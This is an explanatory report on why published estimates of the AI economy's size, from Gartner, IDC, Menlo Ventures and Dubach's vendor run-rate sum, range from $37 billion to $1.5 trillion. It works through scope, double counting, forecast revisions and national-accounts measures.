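# Why estimates of the size of the AI economy disagree and how forecasters should use them

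## What "the size of the AI economy" can mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do tasks people normally need intelligence for, such as understanding speech, recognising images, making decisions and writing software. "The AI economy" is a loose name for the activity of all the businesses involved in making and selling these systems. Some make chips, some assemble servers or run data centres, some train models (programs that learn from large amounts of data to produce answers), and others sell finished products to households and companies. Market research firms, investors, statistical offices and AI companies publish figures for the size of the AI economy, and two figures for the same year can be very far apart.

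Published estimates of the size of the AI economy in 2025 run from $37 billion to about $1.5 trillion. The low figure comes from Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) at Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm with a stake in the AI company Anthropic. They estimated what companies spent on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code), without counting chips. The high figure, forty times as large, comes from the research and advisory firm Gartner (2025), which forecast in September 2025 that worldwide AI spending would reach $1.479 trillion, including spending on phones and PCs with AI features. Both figures have been called the size of "the AI market". CIO Dive (2025), a news site for technology executives, used the phrase for Gartner's forecast, and Dubach (2026), who tried to reconcile four of the published totals in *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue*, found the trade press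 using it for all four.

Dubach concludes that none of the four estimates is wrong, and that seems fair as far as the counting goes. Each publisher chose a different scope, meaning the list of products, firms, buyers and countries that an estimate counts. But even two analysts who agreed on the same list of firms could publish very different totals, because there are several ways to measure what those firms do.

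### The basic measures in one example

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles gross domestic product (GDP), defines gross output for most industries as sales or revenue from production. Summed over an economy, gross output is the total sales of all firms, including their sales to one another. Final spending counts only what the last buyer pays. Value added is a firm's sales minus what it buys from other firms and uses up. It pays for wages, taxes and profits, and summed over an economy it equals GDP. For the US economy as a whole, Joint Economic Committee Republicans (2014), in a staff analysis for Congress, put gross output at nearly double GDP.

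This example follows five invented firms through one year. To keep the sums short, the firms buy nothing from outside the chain.

| Firm | What it sells, and to whom | Sales | Purchases it uses up | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip firm | Chips, to the server maker | $30 | $0 | $30 |
| Server maker | A server, to the cloud company | $40 | $30 | $10 |
| Cloud company | Computing, to the AI developer | $50 | $0 | $50 |
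| AI developer | Model access, to the app firm | $70 | $50 | $20 |
| App firm | A finished service, to its customers | $100 | $70 | $30 |
| Total | | $290 | $150 | $140 |

Total sales are 30 + 40 + 50 + 70 + 100 = $290. Final spending on the service is the $100 that the app firm's customers paid. The $190 difference is double counting, or adding the same dollar more than once. For example, the $30 of chips is counted on its own, again in the $40 price of the server, and again in the price at each later stage.

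Value added comes to 30 + 10 + 50 + 20 + 30 = $140. It exceeds $100 because the cloud company bought a server that will last for years, so its $40 is capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and servers). National accountants treat that purchase as investment, a kind of final spending, and do not subtract it from the cloud company's sales. Adding up spending gives the same total, since GDP is consumption plus investment plus government spending plus exports minus imports, which here is 100 + 40 = $140. If the server had worn out within the year and the accountants had treated it as an input, the cloud company's value added would have been $10 and the total $100.

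Suppose that next year the customers pay the same $100, but the cloud company keeps using its server and doesn't order another. Total sales fall from $290 to 50 + 70 + 100 = $220, and value added falls from $140 to $100, even though customers use as much AI as before. A forecaster who treats any measure that includes spending on new capacity as a measure of demand for AI services will overstate growth in demand when building increases and understate it when building declines.

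If the chips come from abroad, value added at home is 10 + 50 + 20 + 30 = $110, or from the buyers' side 100 + 40 − 30 = $110. The customers, the service and the price are the same, but the $30 is now counted in another country's value added.

The example also assumes that the app's customers are households. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2025), economists at BEA, work through a case where the customer is a business in *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence*. A software company pays $25 for three months' use of an AI code generator and sells $100 of custom software. They treat the short licence as an input, so the $25 does not appear separately in final spending. Industry output is $125 and GDP is $100, of which $25 is the AI provider's value added. Similarly, if the app's buyers in the five-firm chain were businesses that used the service up in their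 own production, the $100 would be included in the price of whatever they sold and would not appear separately in final spending, but the five firms' value added would still be $140.

Run rates and adoption rates are further from the national accounts. A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a year. If the app firm's sales grew all year and reached $12 in December, its run rate is 12 × 12 = $144, although it took in only $100 that year. The faster a company grows, the wider that gap. An adoption rate is the share of firms or people who say they use AI or are observed paying for it. It doesn't measure spending, so a company that tried the app once counts the same as one that runs its whole support desk on it.

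Real supply chains overlap much as the invented one does. Gartner's 2025 forecast lists AI chips ($209 billion) and AI servers ($268 billion) separately, and Software Strategies Blog (2026) reports that Gartner noted in a later edition that a chip and the server around it both count towards the total. Dubach put the annualised AI sales of the hardware makers Dell, SuperMicro, HPE and Arista at roughly $77 billion. After he subtracted the chips he had already counted as sales by Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, about $10.75 billion remained. Further along the chain, CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, got 67% of its revenue from Microsoft, which resold that capacity to its own customers.

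### Questions that separate any two estimates

Given two figures for "the AI economy", six questions will usually locate the disagreement.

- Which products? One publisher is enough to show the effect. For 2025 Gartner has published $1.479 trillion for all AI spending, $644 billion for generative AI (the March forecast by Gartner (2025)) and $39 billion for AI models and platforms (the July figure from Gartner (2026)). The $39 billion is within $2 billion of Menlo's estimate, so scope alone can open up the whole range, though the two small figures cover different products and their closeness is partly luck. The boundaries can be old ones that have nothing to do with AI. IDC, a rival research firm, counts telecom services as IT spending and Gartner does not, according to The Next Platform's *Dicing, Slicing, And Augmenting Gartner’s AI Spending Forecast* (2025).

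- Whose sales? An analyst can ask buyers what they spent or ask sellers what they earned. Tully and colleagues surveyed about 500 decision-makers at large companies and combined the answers with a model of the market, which leaves households out. An analyst who starts from sellers has to deal with resale. Microsoft earns money by selling access to OpenAI's models, and Dubach deducts $11 billion so as not to count those sales under both names.

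- Which country? Menlo's respondents were all in the United States, whereas Gartner's totals are worldwide. GDP is different again, since it covers what a country produces, wherever the buyers are.

- Which period? Calendar years, company financial years and run rates often stand side by side in one table. Nvidia's data centre business took in $62.3 billion in the last quarter of its 2026 financial year, which Dubach multiplies by four to get about $249 billion. His sum of such run rates, $100–135 billion after adjustments, sits next to three totals for 2025, but many of the inputs date from the first months of 2026. In a market growing this fast, a few months' difference is not a detail.

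- Actual or forecast? Gartner's $1.479 trillion was a forecast made when 2025 still had more than three months to run. By May 2026 Gartner (2026) had the same year at $1.765 trillion, and its October edition, as Software Strategies Blog (2026) reports it, at $1.80 trillion. This makes it dangerous to take a growth rate across editions. Dividing October's figure for 2026, $2.75 trillion, by the original figure for 2025 gives growth of 86%. Within the October edition growth is 53%.

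- Current or constant prices? Nearly all the published totals are in current dollars. To get from dollars to quantities one needs a price index, a measure of price change, and for AI the choice of index could swamp everything else. Dubach finds that the price of input to flagship models fell about 96% between February 2023 and October 2025. At that rate a dollar bought 25 times as much text processing at the end as at the start, so flat revenue would have concealed a 25-fold rise in use. For chips and servers the correction runs the other way, because, as Highfill and colleagues note, AI demand has pushed their prices up. They also point out that government agencies do not yet collect prices specifically for AI products.

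### Why AI has no industry code

Official statistics settle these questions for industries like insurance but not for AI, because of how statisticians classify the economy. The United States, Canada and Mexico share one scheme, the North American Industry Classification System (NAICS), and revise it every five years. According to Statistics Canada's *Revising the North American Industry Classification (NAICS) Canada 2022 Version 1.0* (2026), NAICS groups establishments, such as factories or offices, by the similarity of their inputs, labour skills and production processes, rather than primarily by what they produce. By that test, a chip plant and a software office have almost nothing in common, even if all their output goes into the same AI product.

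So AI is spread across the scheme. Highfill and colleagues find it mainly in manufacturing (accelerator chips), information (software publishing) and professional services (research, computer systems design). According to the Georgetown University Library guide to industry codes, AI has no code of its own. The closest match is code 541715, research and development in the physical, engineering and life sciences, which includes AI research as an example but also covers work on farming, forests and fisheries. Product categories don't isolate AI either. Highfill and colleagues find no category that is solely AI in the detailed US tables of what each industry makes and buys, although the tables distinguish three kinds of powered saw blade for woodworking.

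Large technology companies are even harder to sort. A company like Amazon has shops, warehouses and data centres, and Statistics Canada warns that putting such a company in a single sector misrepresents what it does.

AI may eventually get its own industry code, but not soon. The Canadian version of NAICS for 2027 adds industries for short-term rentals, electric vehicle batteries and workforce accommodation, but none for AI. Statistics Canada did receive a request to review the subsector that contains data centres, citing their growing role in AI. It deferred the review to the next revision because research had barely begun and there was not enough time left for consultations. There are practical constraints as well as conceptual ones, since the agency must be able to collect and publish data on any new industry and tries not to break its time series. A clearly bounded activity can get its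 own class quickly. In the newest international classification, the UN Statistics Division lists a class for video game development and puts all remaining programming, where AI software would naturally fall, in a class for "other" programming.

Without a code, statisticians can still build a satellite account, an official table that gathers one theme, such as tourism, from across the national accounts. Highfill and colleagues describe how an AI account might work. Statisticians would first have to define AI production, then estimate the AI share of each mixed category from outside data such as company filings or job statistics. Building a new account often takes years. *DZ.7 Improving the visibility of Artificial Intelligence in the national accounts*, an endorsed guidance note from the Inter-Secretariat Working Group on National Accounts, is part of the same effort at the international level.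 In the meantime, private firms produce their own estimates, each with a different scope and no official total to check against.

### Money and capabilities

A forecaster who asks how big the AI economy is may want to know how much money AI moves or how capable AI is becoming. Capabilities are what AI systems can do, as measured by benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) and by the length of the tasks they complete. Forecasters may be tempted to use dollar figures as a stand-in for capabilities because the figures go up and look comparable from year to year.

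The code generator in the BEA example shows why the link between dollars and capabilities is loose. The AI provider's contribution is $25, the price of the licence. If next year's version does twice as much of the work at the same price, the contribution is still $25. Highfill and colleagues say that the gain should show up in the software company's surplus, where nobody can separate it from the rest of the company's profit. Falling prices can also hide progress. Spending can also rise before capabilities do, as when cloud companies buy servers, in the words of Gartner's May release, "in anticipation of the workloads". And some spending has little to do with what models can do. Gartner's total goes up when people replace their phones on the usual schedule and the new ones have AI features.

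Some evidence suggests, however, that spending figures for a particular use may follow capabilities better than broad ones. Menlo's estimate of company spending on AI coding tools rose from $550 million to $4.0 billion in a single year, and Tully and colleagues attributed the rise to models that could now read entire codebases and carry out multi-step tasks. Menlo profits if people believe this explanation, but it is plausible.

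Even among dollar measures, the right figure depends on the question. For a lender, Dubach would count only the revenue supported by filings and executives' dollar disclosures, which he puts at $63–73 billion. For someone asking whether AI is changing the economy, he would use Gartner's $1.479 trillion, because he considers what buyers spend the relevant signal even if they never chose the AI. This second recommendation is hard to accept, because much of that money would have been spent on phones and PCs anyway and the total counts some chips twice. Value added is designed to answer that question, but no statistical office yet publishes a regular series of it for AI.

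## Gartner's total for everything sold with AI in it

Gartner's total is the broadest of the widely quoted figures. The press has mostly repeated its May forecast of $2.59 trillion for 2026, but Gartner updated that forecast in November, raising 2026 to $2.746 trillion and 2027 to $4 trillion. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reproduced the whole November table in *Gartner预测：2027年全球人工智能支出将突破4万亿美元* (2026). The table has no column for 2025, so the 2025 figures below come from the May forecast.

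| Billions of dollars | 2025 (May edition) | 2026 (May edition) | 2026 (November edition) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI infrastructure | 976 | 1,432 | 1,563 |
| AI services | 436 | 586 | 576 |
| AI software | 283 | 453 | 458 |
| AI cybersecurity | 26 | 51 | 51 |
| AI agents and assistants | no line | no line | 30 |
| Generative AI models | 15 | 33 | 28 |
| Platforms for data science and machine learning | 21 | 30 | 26 |
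| Platforms for building AI applications | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| AI data | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 1,765 | 2,596 | 2,746 |

The largest line, "infrastructure", includes more than the data centres its name suggests. In May Gartner listed its contents as AI servers, rented AI computing, networking equipment, AI chips and devices (mainly phones and PCs). Services are the work of consultants and contractors who help companies plan, install and run AI. Software includes existing products to which the vendor has added AI features. AI models make up 1% of the total.

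### Phones, PCs and consulting projects

In September 2025 Gartner still listed phones and PCs on their own lines. It counted $298 billion of "GenAI smartphones" and $90 billion of AI PCs for that year. Together they made up 26% of the total, far more than the $268 billion for AI servers.

Gartner's press releases do not define AI phones or AI PCs, or state how much of their price Gartner counts. In its July forecast for all IT spending, Gartner (2026) put 2025 spending on all devices at $790 billion. AI phones and PCs come to half of that, which is only possible if Gartner counts their full price.

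An $800 phone that can summarise messages therefore adds $800 to the AI total, even if its owner would have bought a new phone anyway. The September 2025 forecast had spending on AI phones and PCs rising by $149 billion in 2026, while the July 2026 forecast has spending on all devices rising by only $78 billion. The forecasts were made ten months apart, so the comparison is rough, but about half of the growth in AI devices seems to come from people buying them in place of devices without AI.

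AI services show the same pattern and, by coincidence, the same numbers. Gartner expects spending on AI services to grow by $149 billion in 2026 and spending on all IT services by $78 billion. If AI services are a subset of IT services, spending on other services must fall by about $71 billion. Some companies may be dropping old projects to pay for AI ones. But Gartner analyst John-David Lovelock describes companies hiring contractors for small projects to use AI features in software they already own. Much of that work probably replaces routine upgrades they would have bought anyway.

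Software is harder to judge because Gartner does not state whether it counts the whole subscription to a product with an AI assistant or only the extra charge for the assistant. AI software comes to 31% of all software spending in 2026, which looks high for extra charges alone.

### Chips inside servers

An AI chip usually reaches its user inside a server, and a cloud company often rents that server out. Gartner's forecast has separate lines for the chip, the server and the rent. Gartner could avoid double counting by subtracting the overlap from the total or by leaving it out of the individual lines.

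Gartner does not subtract anything from the total. The nine lines for 2025 in its September 2025 table add up to $1,478,634 million, exactly the total it printed.

Gartner could avoid counting AI chips twice in two ways, but neither fits the numbers. It might count only the chips that did not go into a server, phone or PC, but then $209 billion of AI chips would have gone into other things in 2025. Or it might leave the chips out of the server line. The full price of AI servers would then be 268 + 209 = $477 billion. Gartner puts all data centre equipment that year at $506 billion, which would leave $29 billion for everything without AI in it, including ordinary servers, storage and networking.

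So the chips almost certainly count twice. Gartner does not mention this in its releases of September 2025 and of January, May and November 2026. The only admission is in a later note that Software Strategies Blog reported.

Double counting of AI chips could reach $209 billion, or 14% of the total, if every AI chip sold in 2025 ended up in a product that Gartner also counted. Rented computing could add much less. In August Gartner (2026) forecast $42.3 billion of it for 2026, with $23.3 billion for running models and $19 billion for training them. Even if all of that rent went towards servers already in the total, the overlap would be under 2% of the total. Models and apps add more overlap, because the price of a model covers rented computing and the price of an app covers the model, but Gartner's total includes only $28 billion for models.

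Nobody can repeat this test on the newer tables, because since January Gartner has put all the hardware in one line, a loss of detail that the technology news site ITdaily noted at the time. In November Gartner did give one component, $528 billion for AI servers in 2026. Subtracting that and the rented computing leaves about $990 billion of "infrastructure" for chips, networking equipment, phones and PCs. If the September 2025 forecast for devices still holds, phones and PCs are about a third of the whole infrastructure segment.

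### Why the total for 2025 keeps changing

| Edition | 2025 ($ billion) | 2026 ($ billion) | Growth within the edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1,479 | 2,023 | 37% |
| January 2026 | 1,757 | 2,528 | 44% |
| May 2026 | 1,765 | 2,596 | 47% |
| September 2026 | about 1,810 (implied) | about 2,700 | 49.5% |
| November 2026 | not given | 2,746 | not given |

The big jump came in January, when Gartner (2026) published a total for 2025 that was $279 billion higher than the one it had forecast four months earlier. It also rearranged the categories, and it did not explain either change. Sorting the old lines into the new categories shows where the money appeared:

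- Services rose by $157 billion, from $283 billion to $439 billion.
- Hardware rose by $81 billion.
- Software, cybersecurity, platforms and data together rose by $40 billion.
- Models rose by $0.2 billion.

Some of this difference comes from better data. In January Gartner expected spending on AI servers to grow 49% in 2026 and to reach 17% of the total, which implies about $290 billion for 2025. That is 8% above the September figure of $268 billion, an unremarkable revision given that cloud companies were raising their budgets all year.

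Sales data from the last months of a year, however, probably don't explain why the services market was 56% larger than expected, particularly when the forecast for models, a much newer market, barely moved. A wider scope is the more likely explanation. The name of the underlying client report also changed, from one on "AI in IT Spending" to one on "AI Spending". Networking equipment had no line in September 2025 but was in the infrastructure segment by May. None of this proves that the scope widened, but Gartner could easily clarify whether it did.

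These increases to the 2025 figure inflate any growth rate calculated across editions. May's figure for 2026 is 76% above the previous September's figure for 2025, but that combines the 47% growth within the May edition with the 19% that Gartner had added to its 2025 figure (1.471 × 1.194 is about 1.76). Someone who reported 76% as the growth rate would be mistaking, at least in part, a longer list of products for faster growth.

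The revisions since January look more like responses to real changes in the market. Between January and November, Gartner raised its total for 2027 by $713 billion, from $3.34 trillion to $4.05 trillion. Infrastructure accounted for $649 billion of the increase, while the services forecast fell slightly. The clearest evidence is in the server category, which has kept the same name throughout. Gartner's forecast of server spending in 2026 was $330 billion in September 2025, about $430 billion in January and $528 billion in November. Some of the increase reflects higher prices rather than more machines. Gartner expects server spending to grow another 81% in 2027 and attributes part of that growth to "memflation", its word for the effect of more expensive memory chips on server prices.

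Other lines hardly change. The AI cybersecurity figures are identical, to the million dollars, in January and May, and they match November's after rounding. Gartner evidently doesn't re-estimate every market every quarter, so a new edition includes some old estimates.

Gartner announced one change of scope. In September 2026, it moved general-purpose agents and assistants out of AI software into their own line and added the ones that consumers buy (Gibson, 2026, *AI spend soars to unprecedented levels*; Kitson, 2026, *Gartner expects global AI spending to grow by 49.5% in 2026*). Until then, the total apparently included the full price of a phone with AI features but not what its owner paid for a chatbot. The new line is $30 billion for 2026, rising to $67 billion in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Gartner Forecasts Global AI Spending Will Reach $4.05 Trillion in 2027* (2026). The change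 can therefore explain at most $30 billion of the $150 billion that Gartner added to its 2026 forecast between May and November.

### The platforms and models series

In July Gartner published a much narrower forecast of what end users spend on AI models and the platforms for building with them. It put this market at $39.3 billion in 2025 and $64.3 billion in 2026, an increase of 63%. The 2026 figure consists of $23.4 billion for general-purpose generative models, $4.9 billion for specialised ones, $26.4 billion for data science platforms and $9.5 billion for platforms to build applications.

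The $64 billion matches the sum of the model and platform lines in the November table (28 + 26 + 10). The two estimates are therefore compatible, because the narrow market is part of the broad one and makes up 2.3% of it.

The narrow series excludes phones, servers and chips, so it avoids most of the problems above. But it also leaves out AI features inside other software and the separate line for agents and assistants, which probably includes chatbot subscriptions. Gartner revises this series too. In May its three lines totaled $43.4 billion for 2025 and $70.9 billion for 2026, and by July both figures were about 9% lower. Growth was almost the same within each edition, at 63% or 64%. Comparing July's figure for 2026 with May's figure for 2025 gives only 48%, so mixing editions can also make growth look too slow.

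In one of the revisions, Gartner cut its 2026 forecast for generative AI models by 13%, from $32.6 billion to $28.3 billion. A forecaster could misread Gartner's own September summary as an increase in that forecast, because Gartner said it had raised its 2026 growth rate from 110% to 117% and linked the change to demand for specialised models. The growth rate went up because Gartner had cut its 2025 figure by a larger percentage, 16%, from $15.5 billion to $13.0 billion.

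### Who uses the total, and for what

Gartner writes for companies that sell technology and executives who buy it, and says its quarterly IT reports help clients "understand market opportunities and challenges". It builds the IT forecast from the sales of more than a thousand vendors. Its releases don't describe the method for the AI forecast, but the categories seem to reflect a seller's point of view. A chipmaker wants to know how many dollars of AI chips customers will buy, and a phone maker wants the same figure for phones. The overlap between the two markets doesn't matter to either company. Each line can be a sensible answer to one seller's question, but adding the lines together counts the overlap twice.

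Journalists mostly use Gartner's total. IANS's *Global AI spending to surge by 49.5 pc this year* (2026), a wire story, reported it along with a "$1.2 trillion opportunity" in AI services by 2030. In its headline on the January edition, ITdaily said that AI would account for half of all IT spending by 2027. That share is too high because Gartner's AI total includes chips, while its IT total has no line for them. If the IT total includes chips at all, it counts them once, as part of the equipment that contains them.

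The total is still useful as a rough measure of how much of the world's technology spending now goes on products with AI in them, and its growth within a single edition shows which way Gartner expects that spending to go. Hardware makes up the largest part of the increase in 2026, and cloud companies buy much of it.

Gartner's total is a poor guide to demand for AI itself, and its other work supports this. In October Gartner (2026) estimated that owners of AI data centres would need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover announced capital spending, financing costs and a 12% return. Gartner expects AI-linked revenue of at most $3.6 trillion over that period, according to EconoTimes. If that is right, the owners are spending much more than their customers' spending would justify, and their purchases will keep raising the total for as long as they can pay for them.

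## Four figures for the same year

Three smaller figures for 2025 come closer than Gartner's $1.478 trillion to what customers pay for AI itself: $37 billion from Menlo Ventures, $307 billion from IDC, and $100–135 billion from adding up the run rates that AI vendors disclose. Dubach compiled the last of these, and he also links all four figures in a series of subtractions that starts with Gartner's and ends with Menlo's. Some of the subtractions are valid and others aren't, depending on how the figures are made.

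### Menlo's estimate of company spending

In November 2025, Tully and colleagues surveyed 495 people who bought or developed AI for US companies that were already using it, so the sample leaves out companies that had bought none. Menlo combined the survey answers with a market model based on public information and press reports about what AI vendors earn. It has not published the model, so outsiders can't reproduce the $37 billion estimate.

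A little over half of the money, $19 billion, went to applications:

- $8.4 billion for tools that any employee might use, mostly assistants such as ChatGPT Enterprise and Microsoft Copilot
- $7.3 billion for tools for one department, of which coding took $4.0 billion
- $3.5 billion for tools for one industry, with healthcare the largest

The other $18 billion went to what Menlo calls infrastructure. Companies paid $12.5 billion for direct access to models, $4.0 billion for training them and $1.5 billion for software that stores data and connects it to the models. Besides chips, Menlo leaves out AI features inside existing software and what cloud companies charge for running models. The exclusion of AI features is hard to apply consistently. Menlo counts Microsoft Copilot but not the assistant inside Intuit's accounting software, presumably because customers pay for Copilot separately.

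Some of the $37 billion is probably counted twice. An app maker pays an AI developer for access to a model and recovers the cost in the price of its app. Menlo counts both that payment and what customers pay for the app, and does not mention a deduction. In the invented five-firm chain, this would mean adding the app firm's $100 to the AI developer's $70. The overlap can't exceed $12.5 billion, and it is smaller if many companies bought model access to build tools for themselves.

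Menlo's total also leaves out some spending. Menlo estimates that 27% of application spending starts with individual users rather than a purchasing department, and that the share would be close to 40% if it counted employees who pay for chatbots with their own cards. For both percentages to hold, those employees must be spending about $4 billion that is not in the total.

Menlo handles changes of scope better than Gartner does. When it stopped counting the cost of running models, it recalculated its older figures to $1.7 billion for 2023 and $11.5 billion for 2024. The 3.2-fold growth it reports for 2025 is therefore measured on the same scope in both years.

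### IDC's several figures for 2025

IDC's *Worldwide GenAI 2025 Predictions*, a booklet from 2024, forecast that companies worldwide would invest $307 billion in "AI solutions" in 2025. People often quote this forecast next to Menlo's figure as if IDC had measured it.

The forecast covers software, hardware (servers, storage and rented computing) and consulting and other services, but not phones or PCs. IDC's *Worldwide Spending on Artificial Intelligence Forecast to Reach $632 Billion in 2028* (2024) counts software only if the AI is "central and critical to the function of the application" and includes some machine learning. A program that detects fraud would count, while a spreadsheet with an added chatbot probably would not.

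Two features of IDC's $307 billion affect any comparison with Menlo's figure. Only $69.1 billion of it is generative AI, and the rest is older technology, such as speech recognition and software that predicts which customers will default. IDC also counts equipment that cloud companies and other service providers buy, and it expected "AI infrastructure provisioning" to be the largest single use for most of the period to 2028. Because IDC counts rent for that equipment too, the same server can be counted twice, once when a cloud company buys it and again when a customer rents it.

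IDC has published several other figures for the same year:

| When IDC published it | Figure for 2025 ($ billion) | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 307 | AI solutions |
| October 2024 | 337 | "technology to support AI" |
| October 2024 | 227 | "AI spending" |
| August 2025 | about 430 (implied) | AI |
| February 2026 | 334 | AI infrastructure only |

The two October figures come from a single press release, in which IDC (2024) did not explain how they relate to each other. The August 2025 figure has to be calculated from IDC's *Agentic AI to Dominate IT Budget Expansion Over Next Five Years* (2025), which forecasts spending of $1.3 trillion in 2029 after growth of 31.9% a year from 2025. Working back four years gives 1,300 ÷ 1.319⁴, or about $430 billion. This assumes steady growth, but the error is probably small, since the same method applied to the 2024 forecast gives $294 billion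 for 2025, and IDC published $307 billion.

The last row comes from a separate count of AI servers and storage. In *AI Infrastructure Spending Reached a Record $86B in Q3 2025*, Fernandez (2026) projected $334 billion for the full year, and Dubach reports that the final figure was $318 billion. That is more than the $307 billion IDC had expected companies to spend on AI hardware, software and services combined. Dubach puts hardware at about 24% of IDC's forecast, or $74 billion, though this is approximate because his shares for the three categories add up to 105%. Some of the difference may be due to scope, but a forecast made in 2024 also could not have allowed for how much cloud companies would build in 2025.

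IDC's newer forecasts are much higher. *The AI Supercycle* (Whalen, 2026), a presentation by IDC's chief product and research officer, appears to put AI spending at $940 billion in 2026. The 2024 forecast would have reached $396 billion by then at its stated growth rate of 29%. Whalen also expects companies other than service providers to spend $400 billion on AI platforms and services in 2026, which is very close to the older figure. The new total may be higher because it includes far more of the spending by cloud companies. The contents list of IDC's paid guide has a section on changes for the 2025 release, so IDC did change its categories, but the list doesn't describe the changes.

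### The sum of vendors' run rates

Dubach examined 68 companies, 42 of them publicly traded. He graded each revenue figure from A, for a separate line in a US securities filing, to F, for an outside estimate or a company's own label for its whole revenue. He then sorted the companies into layers and removed sales already counted in another layer.

| Layer | Run rate before deductions ($ billion) | After deductions ($ billion) |
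|---|---|---|
| Chips | 254 | 0 |
| Server makers | 73 | 7 |
| CoreWeave | 6 | 2 |
| Cloud companies | 64 | 53 |
| AI developers | 47 | 40 |
| Applications | 21 | 21 |
| Total | 465 | 123 |

Chips drop out to avoid double counting. They make up 85–90% of what an AI server costs to build, so Dubach credits server makers only with their margin. Besides the $11 billion of OpenAI's models sold through Microsoft, he deducts $7 billion of Anthropic's models sold through Amazon and Google. The $11 billion rests on estimates by bank analysts, and he describes the $7 billion as his own assumption. (Whether the seller or the reseller should record such sales is a question about gross and net revenue.)

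Dubach calls the $123 billion "fully net", but it still contains double counting. AI developers pay cloud companies for computing, and app makers pay AI developers for models. Dubach notes that revenue in one layer is a cost in the next, but he subtracts only the revenue from models that cloud companies resell. In the five-firm chain, his method would still count the cloud company's $50, the AI developer's $70 and the app firm's $100. The total also includes all of OpenAI's run rate, and therefore what households pay for ChatGPT, although Dubach presents the total as business revenue.

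The total also omits AI revenue from Google, Meta, Oracle and others, which do not disclose a dollar figure for it. Dubach thinks they would add $15–25 billion.

Using run rates from early 2026 is a bigger problem for anyone who wants a figure for 2025. Microsoft's run rate of $37 billion was up 123% on a year earlier, which puts the rate in early 2025 at about $16.6 billion. If growth was steady in between, Microsoft's AI business took in roughly $23 billion during calendar 2025, about 40% less than the $37 billion in the sum.

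The same mismatch leads Dubach into an error. He writes that Menlo's $37 billion would not cover even the combined run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2025. By his own figures, those rates were $20 billion and $9 billion, or $29 billion together. His sum instead uses the rates from February and March 2026, $25 billion and $19 billion, which total $44 billion.

### The steps from $1.478 trillion to $37 billion

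Dubach's chain has eight deductions.

| What Dubach removes | Amount ($ billion) | What is left ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point: Gartner's forecast for 2025 | | 1,478 |
| Phones and PCs with AI features | 389 | 1,089 |
| AI services | 282 | 807 |
| AI servers | 268 | 539 |
| Software and other items outside IDC's scope | 232 | 307 (IDC) |
| Resellers' margins, consulting, regional price differences, undisclosed sales | 184 | 123 (vendor sum) |
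| Revenue without a filing or an executive's dollar figure behind it | 50.5 | 72.5 |
| Server makers' margins and CoreWeave's sales to customers other than Microsoft | 9.3 | 63.2 |
| Non-US sales, AI that is not generative, consumer sales | 26 | 37 (Menlo) |

The deduction for phones and PCs is the best supported of the large ones, because Gartner published the amounts for both and IDC's description of its scope doesn't include consumer devices. This deduction explains 27% of the gap between the highest and lowest figures.

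The amounts for servers and services also come from Gartner, but Dubach should not have removed them in full, because IDC counts servers and services too. He gives two amounts for the services deduction, $282 billion in his table and roughly $200 billion in his text, including the August 2026 update. With the smaller number, the deductions total $1,089 billion and the result differs from IDC's figure by $82 billion.

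That leaves $539 billion of Gartner's total, made up of chips, software, rented computing and models. Dubach then subtracts another $232 billion without itemising it. This is exactly the amount needed to reach IDC's $307 billion, so it looks like a balancing figure. The two totals agree but cover different spending, since Dubach's contains no AI servers or consulting, while hardware and services make up nearly half of IDC's.

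The next deduction, $184 billion, is almost entirely estimated. Dubach assigns $40–60 billion to resellers' margins, $60–80 billion to consulting, $20–30 billion to regional price differences and $15–25 billion to companies that do not disclose AI revenue. These ranges add up to $135–195 billion, and he gives no source for them where he sets them out. The gap also depends on which IDC forecast he starts from. Starting from the $430 billion implied by the August 2025 forecast would leave him about $120 billion more to explain.

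The figures from filings and earnings calls are the best documented part of the work. The AI revenues of 14 named companies add up to the $63.2 billion total, led by Microsoft ($26 billion after the deduction for OpenAI) and Amazon ($15 billion). Readers can check most of these figures against what executives told investors.

But even here one deduction seems wrong. Dubach still subtracts the $11 billion from Microsoft's figure, although he has already excluded OpenAI's revenue at this stage as insufficiently documented, so there is no double counting to correct. Adding the $11 billion back would raise the total to about $74 billion. He makes no similar deduction from Amazon's $15 billion, even though it includes sales of Anthropic's models.

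The final deduction consists of $14–18 billion of sales outside the United States, $8–12 billion of AI that is not generative and a small amount of consumer spending. Dubach concedes that "some of this convergence is coincidental", but that is too generous. The deduction cuts the $63.2 billion to about the size of Menlo's $37 billion without reconciling the two, because they include few of the same sales. About two-thirds of the $63.2 billion is Microsoft's and Amazon's AI revenue, much of it from cloud services that Menlo excludes. Tully and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic receive 67% of what companies spend on model access, and Dubach has already removed both companies from the total.

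The deduction for non-US sales may not belong in the chain. Dubach writes that Menlo explicitly limits its market estimate to the United States, but Menlo applies that limit to its survey sample. Its description of scope has no geographic limit, and many of the vendors whose revenue it estimates sell worldwide.

IDC's own figures connect its estimate to Menlo's in fewer steps. Removing non-generative AI cuts IDC's total from $307 billion to $69.1 billion, so older kinds of AI account for $238 billion of the gap. The remaining $32 billion would cover the hardware and consulting that Menlo excludes, along with any forecasting error. In Dubach's chain, non-generative AI accounts for only $8–12 billion, because he removes it last, after other deductions have already taken out most of it. The amount attributed to each reason therefore depends heavily on the order of the deductions.

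The best evidence that scope causes most of the disagreement is that estimates of a single category are close. Menlo's estimate for model access in 2025 is $12.5 billion, and Gartner's revised figure for generative AI models is $13.0 billion. These estimates differ by 4% even though the two firms define the category slightly differently, while the totals differ by a factor of 40.

### Market reports and compound growth

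Many other figures for "the AI market" come from firms that write one report and sell it to many customers. IDC works partly in this way, and so do Grand View Research, MarketsandMarkets and Precedence Research. The free summary of such a report usually gives a market size for a recent base year, a much larger size for a distant year, and the annual growth rate that connects them. The firms tend to describe their methods in general terms, such as interviews with people in the industry combined with company reports and other published sources. These methods are reasonable, but to interpret the figure a reader also needs to know which products it includes and how the firm treated overlaps.

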